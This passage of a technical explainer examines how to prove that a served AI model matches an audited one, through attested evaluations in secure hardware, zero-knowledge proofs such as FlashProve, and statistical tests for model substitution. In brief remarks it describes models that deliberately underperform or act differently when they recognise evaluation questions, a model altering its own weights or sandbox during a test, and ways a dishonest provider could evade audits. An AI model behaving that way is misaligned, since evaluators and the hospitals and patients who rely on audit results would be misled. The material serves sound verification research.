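| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
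| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A typical summary was 38 tokens long, so the TEE needed about 20 seconds to write one, while the GPU would have needed about a fifth of a second.

Schnabl and colleagues say the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but in their table that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without a TEE ($2.61 / $0.12 ≈ 21.7). The ratio with the TEE is $5.80 / $0.12, or about 48.

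Most of this cost comes from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. Adding the TEE reduced the speed by only about 10 per cent, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens a second. The TEE more than doubled the price because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine to give it four cores.

The scores don't isolate the effect of the TEE either, since the GPU ran the model at higher precision. The three processor set-ups ran the same 4-bit model, but their MMLU scores still differed by four points, partly because the model's choice of words is somewhat random. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, so these differences mean little. The model gave 12 toxic answers in the TEE and 13 on the GPU.

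### Testing a smaller copy of the deployed model

In the hospital example, the auditor tested the 4-bit copy and the nurse used the original. Schnabl and colleagues say the preparation step lets a provider deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the copy is "a valid approximation". But the signed statement shows only that the TEE made the copy from the original, not that the two behave alike.

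Many different originals round to the same copy. With the 0.05 spacing used earlier, weights of 0.08 and 0.12 both become 0.10. Any original that rounds to the tested copy could go through the preparation step and be credited with the copy's score, so a dishonest provider could look for an original that behaves badly but whose copy behaves well.

The quantization attack described earlier does the opposite, producing a harmful copy from a safe original. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites a success rate of 88.7 per cent for one such attack. An attacker could plausibly adapt the method to make the original harmful and the copy safe, though Schnabl and colleagues don't test this.

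With an honest provider, the copy's score is some evidence about the original, but how much depends on the behaviour in question. Schnabl and colleagues compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies outside the TEE:

| | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.443 | 0.488 | 0.490 |
| Toxic answers out of 500 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

On MMLU, the 4-bit copy got 56.2 per cent of its valid answers right and the 8-bit copy 57.5 per cent. The 2-bit copy did worse, mostly because it more often failed to give a valid answer.

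Schnabl and colleagues suggest that quantization has little effect on toxicity. One version gave 12 toxic answers and another gave 11, but these could have come from 23 different prompts. The sample is also small. Twelve toxic answers in 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 4 per cent, so one version could be twice as toxic as another without the test showing it.

To support a claim about the original, an auditor could run both versions on the same questions, or on a sample if the original takes a lot of compute to run, and publish how often their answers agree. Agreement on ordinary questions would still do little to rule out a hidden trigger. A simpler solution is to serve the copy that the auditor tested, which the protocol allows. The hospital would get a somewhat less accurate model, but the score would apply to the model it uses.

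Sharif proposes a different safeguard in a draft he submitted to the IETF in March 2026, which is not an adopted standard. Whoever quantizes a model would sign a record of the rounding errors in each layer, and users would reject a copy whose errors were unusually large. This might reveal crude tampering, but probably not an attack that kept every weight within the normal rounding distance.

Somebody would also have to recompute the errors, because a signature on the record would be valid even if the figures were wrong. In the draft's example, the largest error in a layer is 0.0012 and the mean squared error is 0.00003, which is impossible because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, 0.00000144.

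### Including prompts, filters and settings

A score applies to the weights together with the system prompt and sampling settings used in the test. The prototype's test program gave the model a different system prompt for each benchmark, such as an instruction to act as a professional summariser or a helpful assistant. It also varied the sampling settings, using a temperature of 0.1 for summaries and 0.3 for the toxicity test.

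The digest of the test program could cover these choices, but the serving step doesn't require the provider to use the same ones. Example Health could give its drug-advice assistant different instructions, or remove a filter, and the digest of the weights would still match. The nurse would receive a genuine test score alongside an answer from a configuration that was never tested.

To prevent this, the audit TEE would have to load the whole configuration, including any filters, and run the test questions through it. The signed statement would include a combined digest like the one in the hospital's earlier comparison, extended to cover the tokenizer and sampling settings. The serving TEE would then not start if any part differed.

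Every edit to the system prompt would require a new audit, but repeating an automated test on a small model needn't cost much. The prototype limited each answer in the toxicity test to 256 tokens, so 500 answers come to at most 128,000 tokens. At the prototype's price and speed, generating that many tokens would cost about $7.40 and take 19 hours. On the GPU, without the protections, it would cost about 15 cents and take 11 minutes. An evaluation that needs human experts would be much harder to repeat for every change.

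A complete digest still wouldn't guarantee that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Schnabl and colleagues cite models that deliberately underperform during evaluations as one reason for better audits. Their protocol can't detect this, because a model can recognise test questions and answer them differently without any change to its weights.

### Attested evaluations on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Later figures for the hardware alone are lower. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead for NVIDIA's confidential mode of under 7 per cent for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and near zero for one with 70 billion.

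*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, that can produce evidence for most stages of a model's life, including fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and use. Its evidence for an evaluation covers the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score, so it avoids the gap in the earlier pseudocode. For a chat, the evidence also covers the previous messages, since these affect the answer.

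Large datasets may have to stay on a disk that the machine's owner controls, and the owner could alter a record after the TEE had hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the TEE reads it. Programs often read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running digest, so PAL\*M converts each record, together with its position number, into a large number and multiplies the results modulo a prime. If three records gave 3, 5 and 7 and the prime were 11, the product would be 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 in any order. The real prime is 2,048 bits long, so replacing a record would almost certainly change the result.

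The table gives times for Llama-3.1-8B. Both columns use protected hardware, so the difference is the cost of producing the evidence.

| Task | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| MMLU, test data in memory | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes |
| MMLU, test data on disk | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes |
| A single prompt | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
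| A session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

Producing evidence for a single prompt nearly tripled the time taken, mainly because the machine had to hash a 15-gigabyte model. In a 50-prompt session, the machine hashed the model only once, and the session took about 13 per cent longer than it did without evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations, but they calculate it as a share of the total time, including the time spent on evidence.

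*Attestable Audits* assumes that the model fits in the GPU's memory and suggests quantizing it if it doesn't. The auditor would then again have to show that the quantized copy behaves like the original. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs, and a customer can verify the whole group through remote attestation. An auditor could therefore split a larger model across several GPUs and test it at full precision.

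### A confidential test of Google's Gemini

Until recently, public trials of confidential testing used models much smaller than commercial ones. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined ran a trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, using GPT-2 (a model from 2019) and five rows of test data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) concluded that such methods needed significant efficiency improvements before they would be viable for frontier models.

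*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of a commercial model in November. Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a TEE with one H100 GPU on Google's cloud. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, supplied unused prompts from a private benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

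Each side wanted to be sure that the other's code wouldn't copy its secrets out of the TEE, but neither wanted to publish all its own code. The researchers' solution lets each side hide parts of its program, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. Both sides then approve the code before the TEE runs it.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Gemini relied on some proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could check all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't reproduce the individual builds of the TEE's operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the remote attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google as the model's owner, the cloud provider and the verifier of the evidence.

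The pilot is good evidence that an evaluator can test a commercial model in a TEE. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles than computing overhead. But they describe no serving step, so a Gemini customer can't use the pilot's evidence to confirm that the model answering is the one AVERI tested.

"Attestable Audits" also speculates that if a model altered its own weights or sandbox during a test, the digest would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. That would require continuous checking, which ordinary remote attestation doesn't provide.

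The large commercial services also lack the serving step. Ansari found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers request TEE-protected inference through its API, although both companies sell the underlying technology. Ansari estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

Sharif's draft suggests sending the customer the evidence with each response. The web headers would carry the digest of the weights and a signature, and the hospital's software could compare the digest with the one in the evaluator's report. The provider would sign with a key it had linked to a particular deployment. Unless a TEE held that key, the signature would show only what the provider claimed to be running. The draft's chain of records runs from training data to answers but has no entry for an evaluation, so an evaluator would have to publish a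 separate signed statement.

### An estimate for international agreements

Governments might need the same evidence about each other's models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a way for one country to check that another has submitted the right model for evaluation. The model would run in a TEE during both testing and deployment, and the digests would be compared. The inspected country would have to take part, but the other country wouldn't need to rely on its honesty.

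They estimated that a way to prove that the same model was trained, evaluated and deployed would take one to four years to design and put into use. Counting from the report's date of November 2024, that is between late 2025 and late 2028. They rated the feasibility as medium, which in their scheme means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year.

Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. This one assumes political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so slower progress under ordinary conditions wouldn't show that they had misjudged the technology.

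Scher and Thiergart listed the restriction to a single GPU as a remaining problem, which Blackwell has since removed. They were less sure that existing chips could withstand attacks by a state that had them in its own buildings, and thought new chips might be needed. The physical attacks published in 2025 give more reason for that doubt.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This might appeal to two governments, but every machine would hold the weights and the test questions, so a flaw in any one machine could expose both.

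Linking the tested model to its training is harder than linking it to deployment. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the training run and comparing the digest of the resulting weights with the digest of the model in use. The digests would match only if the repeat were exact, and large runs can rarely be repeated exactly.

They also point out that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest that where governments can't stop this, a secure version history could show whether the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes. An evaluator could use this history to see which changes to examine, but a small change to the weights can greatly affect a particular behaviour, so some tests would need repeating.

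If the hardware isn't trustworthy enough, governments could send inspectors to watch the evaluation. The inspectors would need enough access to confirm that the developers were testing the right model, but more access would increase the risk that they would leak the model's secrets.

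## FlashProve: a mathematical proof of which model answered

A provider can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer, so the checker doesn't have to trust a TEE or whoever guards the server. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that does this for a model with about 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released the code under an open licence.

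PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which describes a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. An evaluator could also use FlashProve's proofs to confirm that customers get the model it tested.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

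The hospital can't use a digest of hidden weights to check an answer, because it would need the weights to recompute the answer. A digest can also reveal the weights when there are few possible combinations. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7. There are only 256 possible pairs, so anyone could hash them all and see which one gives the published digest.

A cryptographic commitment solves the second problem by mixing secret random numbers into the calculation. The provider publishes the resulting value and can't later claim that it stands for different weights (the commitment is "binding"). Nobody can work out the weights from the published value (the commitment is "hiding").

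A zero-knowledge proof solves the first problem by letting the provider show that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing them. FlashProve uses a type called a zkSNARK. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists four properties the design is meant to have: a checker accepts an honest proof, nobody can forge one, the proof reveals nothing beyond the statement, and checking it takes much less work than the original calculation.

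### A layer with two weights

Suppose one layer of Example Health's model has the weights 3 and −2 and receives the inputs 5 and 4. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

3 × 5 + (−2) × 4 = 7

To keep the numbers small for the next layer, the model divides by 4 and rounds, which gives 2. A proof system needs equations, so the rounding has to become one too. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a rival proof system, does this by adding half the divisor and naming the remainder. In the example, Example Health would prove that it knows two weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a remainder *r* such that

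- the published commitment stands for *w*₁ and *w*₂
- 5*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ + 2 = 4 × 2 + *r*
- *r* is 0, 1, 2 or 3.

With the real weights, 7 + 2 = 8 + 1, so *r* is 1 and the statement is true. If Example Health had used a cheaper model with the weights 2 and −2, the left side would be 4 and *r* would have to be −4, which violates the third condition. The weights −1 and 3 also satisfy the equation, but they don't match the commitment.

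Example Health still has to convince the checker without showing the weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve uses Reed–Solomon codes, which treat data as a polynomial and compute its value at many points. The two weights could define the line *f*(*t*) = 3 − 2*t*. Example Health would compute *f* at thousands of points and hash the values in pairs, as a transparency log does with its entries, until one root digest remains. If Example Health later changed the second weight to −1, the new line would agree with the old one only at *t* = 0, so revealing the value at almost any random point would expose the change.

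Two opened values would reveal the line and therefore both weights. Example Health can prevent this by adding a random term, so that *f*(*t*) = 3 − 2*t* + *st*² with *s* secret. The calculations use remainders after division by a large prime, which makes any single opened value look random. A second value would start to leak information, so a commitment that hides its weights this way can be opened safely only a limited number of times.

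Using remainders creates another risk. If the prime were 11, the numbers 7 and 18 would leave the same remainder, and a dishonest provider could replace one with the other. So the proof must also show that each value lies in a range too small to contain two such numbers.

A real model has billions of such equations, so the prover combines them using multipliers it can't predict. If two quantities *e*₁ and *e*₂ should both be zero, the checker can test whether *e*₁ + *ce*₂ = 0 for a random *c*. If *e*₂ isn't zero, only one value of *c* could hide the error. If only *e*₁ isn't zero, no value could. Systems of this kind usually derive *c* from a hash of everything the prover has already fixed, so the prover can't choose it and the checker doesn't need to be online.

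### From commitment to verification

In FlashProve, the process has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The provider encodes and hashes the weights, which took about 39 minutes for the test model. A client downloads the resulting commitment of 6.5 MB once.
2. **Answer.** The provider's server replies to the request.
3. **Prove.** A separate program runs a whole-number version of the model over the request and reply and produces the proof. It loads the weights one layer-sized segment at a time, so a single H100 GPU is enough.
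4. **Verify.** The client checks the proof against the commitment. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 18.78 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

These figures come from Help Net Security, which also reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. This agrees with Solberg's limit of 688,127 batches, which is 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. His own system, Sable, lacks this protection, and he calculates that it would reveal closed weights after about 20,000 proofs.

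The prover handled about 110 tokens a second. At that rate, a full batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each would take about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to prove, so a customer would normally read the answer well before the proof arrived.

### One checked token in a window of 1,024

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, using weights that a third party had quantized to 4 bits. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token (about 17 billion of 400 billion). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, much shorter than many real conversations.

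In the main benchmark, each proof checked only one generated token per request, showing that it was the committed model's first choice given the preceding text in the window. If a nurse received a 300-token answer with such a proof, the other 299 tokens could have come from anywhere. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers also tried checking every token of the reply and measured no difference in speed. This is plausible because the prover has to run the model over the whole window anyway.

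Generating the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time across runs as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security. These ratios are for prompt processing, in which a model processes many tokens at once. Generating a reply is slower because the model produces one token at a time, so the ratio would be smaller for a service that mostly generates long answers.

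Even so, a provider that uses 100 GPUs to read prompts would need 7,000 to 9,500 more to prove every request. The hospital could instead wait until it had received the answers, then ask for proofs of a random sample. If the provider had used another model for 5 per cent of the answers, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those about 95 per cent of the time.

An evaluator's test would be more manageable. One GPU would take about 2.6 hours to produce proofs for 1,000 questions with full windows, and the proofs would fill 19 GB. Checking them one after another would take nearly five hours. Because 24 threads check a proof only slightly faster than one thread does, checking 24 proofs at once would cut this to about a quarter of an hour, if the machine had enough memory.

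### Earlier proof systems and two current rivals

Researchers first proved the outputs of small image-recognition networks and then moved on to language models, whose size made them difficult to prove. According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), even the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, produces more than a billion equations if the prover treats the whole model as one calculation. NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with digests of the values that pass between layers.

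| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable (August 2026) | A different model | 53–77 tokens a second |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens a second |
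| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |

The rows differ in hardware, model and what the proof covers, so they allow only a rough comparison. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, addresses the same threat as Anthropic's work, a dishonest provider that quietly uses a smaller model to cut costs. VerInf is the closest comparison because it used the same model as FlashProve. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens, more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf. The VerInf figure comes from Anthropic's report.

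Attestable is a company, not the Attestable Audits design. Infobae notes that the company has not published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company itself labels its benchmarks alpha results.

Sable proves more about each reply than FlashProve does. It covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a seed the server didn't choose, with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and one for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditors of openly published models. An evaluator of a closed model would need the secrecy that FlashProve provides.

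### Why ordinary answers fail an exact check

Most servers use floating-point numbers, so rounding makes their results depend on the order of additions, as it does in training. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order. FlashProve's proofs therefore cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, with lookup tables for the more complicated functions.

This version doesn't always choose the same word as the original. If the floating-point model scores "avoid" at 12.031 and "stop" at 12.029, a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order, and the rest of the reply would then continue from a different word. According to Solberg, FlashProve's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of test text and 9.4 per cent in another. Some of this difference comes from storing the weights at lower precision.

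Even at the lower rate of 6.8 per cent, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts, if each position had an independent chance of differing. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 stored replies that conventional floating-point software had generated, and Ticong reports that none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The researchers didn't run the full cryptographic check on these replies, and the mismatches are no sign that anyone had substituted a model.

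A provider could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number model to its customers. The evaluator would then have to test that version, since it is a different configuration from the floating-point original. The whole-number model might also be less capable. Solberg says FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks, so the effect on Llama 4 Maverick is unknown. In his own tests, the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. His whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B was also slower, generating about 42 per cent fewer tokens per second overall than an 8-bit floating-point version when serving 32 requests at once.

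Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that a proof should cover the floating-point calculation the server actually performed. Despite its name, the preprint is independent of Anthropic. In his design, the server records intermediate values while it answers. A background program then proves that randomly selected steps are each correct to within their expected rounding error. Errors don't build up from layer to layer, because each check starts from the values the server recorded. The commitment also covers hidden prompts and the sampling rule.

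With FlashProve's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Song chose these settings because common forms of cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation. Lowering this tolerance from 50 to 10 per cent would require 2,073 sampled checks instead of 315, and proofs would need about 6.6 times the computing resources. His complete proofs so far are for much smaller models than Anthropic's.

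### The looser policy

FlashProve has its own optional policy for accepting floating-point replies, under which the checker scores every token of a stored reply and accepts some departures from the model's first choice. Ticong points out that the result depends on the limits the checker sets, and that acceptance doesn't establish how the text was generated.

Suppose the limit allowed any word within 1 point of the top score (an invented rule). The nurse has asked about two drugs, and after "These drugs are" the committed model gives "unsafe" a score of 9.1 and "safe" a score of 8.4. Both words would pass, so somebody who tampered with the reply could change "unsafe" to "safe".

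A provider could also have a cheaper model write the reply and run the committed model only to score it. Song calls this laundering but accepts it when every final token follows the committed sampling rule. Under looser limits, the proof would show only that the text was plausible under the committed model.

How the policy combines the scores matters for safety tests. If the committed model would have refused a request, a reply that begins "Certainly" might get a very low score for that word. The following words could still score well, because the model scores each one given the words before it. A limit on the average score might therefore accept a harmful answer that a limit on each token would reject. An evaluator who relied on the policy would need to publish the limits and test them on replies from other models.

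### Prompts, filters and the commitment's owner

FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which many chat services use to vary their answers. A provider can also cut a reply short, and Solberg notes that the shortened version will still pass verification.

To check a proof, the client needs the commitment, the question and the answer. A provider that adds a confidential system prompt would presumably have to disclose it or prove a reply to an input that leaves it out. Filters that run as separate programs are outside the committed weights. Claude Fable 5 passes some questions to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had committed to both models, a proof could show which one had answered, but not whether the classifier had applied the right rule.

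The hospital also can't tell from a valid proof which model the commitment represents. Example Health could commit to an untested model, call it model X and issue valid proofs for every answer. Ticong therefore says customers must get the commitment's identifier from a trusted party that vouches for it.

The evaluator could do this without seeing the weights. It would require a proof with each test answer and publish the identifier in its report. The hospital would then accept only proofs that verify against the same commitment. This would work only if the evaluator tested the whole-number model and kept its questions and answers within 1,024 tokens.

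The provider must make a new commitment after about 16 million proved requests. At a million requests a day, it would need one in just over two weeks. Someone would then have to show that the old and new commitments were made to the same weights, or the evaluator would have to repeat enough of the test to connect its result to the new commitment.

Example Health would have its own concerns about secrecy, because FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Infobae reports that the time taken to generate a proof could also leak information about the weights. Anthropic left the timing problem out of scope for this version.

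### How far to trust the code

Anthropic's team wrote mathematical proofs of the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference. The faster C++ verifier has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the Lean one on every test proof.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Somebody has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A fault in it shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

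According to Ticong, the code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact, so an operator that adopted it would have to fix any security flaws itself. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

Ticong adds that Anthropic had explored a different verification method in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for its safety work, but doesn't describe the method. One candidate is Token-DiFR, though it is unclear whether the Roadmap refers to it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed Token-DiFR with Roy Rinberg, who is also an author of Anthropic's FlashProve announcement. A checker using it compares the tokens in a reply with those a trusted copy of the model predicts, allowing for the small differences rounding normally causes. Song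 points out that such a checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the sampling seed. An evaluator with access to the model could therefore use the method, but a customer of a closed service could not.

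## Tests of hosted models from their answers alone

A customer that gets neither a remote attestation nor a proof can still send requests to a hosted model and study the answers. If the customer also has answers from a source it trusts to run the named model, it can test whether both sets could have come from the same system. These tests are inexpensive and need no help from the provider, but they can't show what caused a difference.

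### Comparing two sets of answers

The simplest tests use questions with only a few possible answers. Language models asked for a random number tend to favour certain numbers, which vary from model to model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use these differences to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models.

Suppose the hospital asks a model's official service for a number from 1 to 10 50 times and gets 7 in 30 of the answers. A reseller's version gives 7 in only 15 of 50. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the gap. A computer mixes all 100 answers together, deals them at random into two groups of 50, and repeats this thousands of times. The number of 7s in the two groups would differ by 15 or more in only about 1 deal in 200.

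The test's null hypothesis is that both services give each answer with the same probability. The auditor rejects this hypothesis if a gap as large as the one observed would be rare if it were true. The false-alarm rate is how often the test flags a service for which the null hypothesis is true, and auditors commonly aim for 5 per cent or less. Power is how often the test flags a service that does differ. Both figures matter because a test that never flagged anything would have no false alarms but would miss every real difference.

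Miao and colleagues ran trials with 16 models. Each audit used five questions and 250 requests, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents. They report high statistical power when a relay replaces the model for every request.

Other methods compare ordinary text. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, compares passages from the service with passages from the reference. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. A rank-based test ranks each answer from the service against a trusted copy's answers to the same prompt, using the probability the model assigns to each answer. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks.

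The auditor can run its own trusted copy of an openly published model as the reference. When checking a reseller of a closed model, it can use the developer's own service instead. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and found no significant differences.

That comparison wouldn't help the hospital if it bought directly from the developer, because it would be comparing the service with itself. The evaluator could solve this by saving a set of the model's answers during testing. The hospital could then compare today's service with the system that was tested, which is also more useful than comparing it with the developer's current service. The hospital can't use OpenAI's system_fingerprint for this because its values changed too often.

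### How much 200 requests can reveal

Partial substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, is harder to detect because most of the answers still come from the model the provider claims to serve. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test for partial substitution called IRIS. The tester asks for random digits or strings and counts the answers that are unusual for the claimed model.

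Let *a* be the share of honest answers that a test flags, *q* the share of the substitute's answers that it flags, and *ε* the share of requests that go to the substitute. The overall share of flagged answers is

*p* = (1 − *ε*)*a* + *εq*

As an invented example, suppose the test flags 1 per cent of honest answers and 20 per cent of substitute answers, and the provider diverts 10 per cent of requests. Then *p* is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. In 200 requests, the auditor should expect about 6 flags, compared with 2 from an honest service.

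The auditor still has to choose how many flags count as a failure. An honest service would produce five or more flags 5.2 per cent of the time and six or more 1.6 per cent of the time, so a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent requires a threshold of six. The dishonest service averages just under six flags, so it would reach the threshold only about 52 per cent of the time.

| Requests | Share diverted | Flags needed to fail | False-alarm rate | Power |
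|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 6 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 200 | 10% | 6 | 1.6% | 52% |
| 200 | 25% | 6 | 1.6% | 98% |
| 400 | 10% | 9 | 2.1% | 82% |

The smaller the share of requests diverted to a substitute model, the more requests a test needs to detect it. Halving that share roughly doubles the number needed if the substitute's answers often look very unusual for the named model, and roughly quadruples it if the two models answer in similar ways.

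In their main trial, Zhang and colleagues mixed real answers from commercial models so that 30 per cent came from a substitute. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. The 85 per cent average covers the 218 of 272 model pairs that an earlier check had found distinct enough to test. The other 54 pairs included closely related models, which a provider trying to cut costs might plausibly substitute.

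### API-TAIL: looking for answers that stay unlikely

Honest hosts may run the same model at different temperatures, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a broader null hypothesis, that the service is running the named model in one of many legitimate configurations.

Their method relies on these settings affecting the whole batch of answers. A higher temperature, for example, makes all the answers somewhat more surprising. A substitute that handles one request in ten leaves the other nine answers alone and adds a few that the named model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. API-TAIL first adjusts for the batch as a whole, then looks for individual answers that still stand out. It has four steps:

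1. The auditor sends 200 varied prompts to the service and keeps the answers.
2. It runs its own copy of the named model over each answer to find the probability of every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. The auditor subtracts the average surprisal the model would expect at that point, adds up the differences over the answer and divides by their standard deviation. A typical answer scores near 0.
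3. It repeats the scoring for temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and chooses the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero.
4. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold.

Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Their surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, and the expected surprisal is 0.80. The rarest word is 1.50 above that, or 2.1 standard deviations, so one rare word isn't enough to flag an answer. If the rarest word appeared in all ten of ten such choices, the total surprisal would be 6.7 standard deviations above its expected value.

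To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the named model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated 2,000 honest audits of each. For each configuration, they found the number of unusual answers that 95 per cent of audits did not exceed, and they used the highest of these numbers. A service failed if it had more unusual answers than the threshold, which was five to eight in 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

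Tests of the method covered two openly published models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They used 143,955 answers, collected for just under $30 from honest hosts and from six substitute models. Short answers were limited to 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature, while long answers were limited to 400 tokens and used each host's default settings.

There were 26 ordinary honest hosts, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. The highest false-alarm rates for any of them were:

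| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.3% | 6.9% |

All four are below the study's limit of 10 per cent, although the last is above the 5 per cent that the threshold was designed to give. The label "honest" is also partly an assumption, because Mei and colleagues did not inspect the weights. They classified hosts using the details each host published and a short check of whether it obeyed the temperature setting.

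For power, they simulated services that sent 10 per cent of requests to a substitute. With 200 requests, API-TAIL caught them at these rates:

| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
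| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
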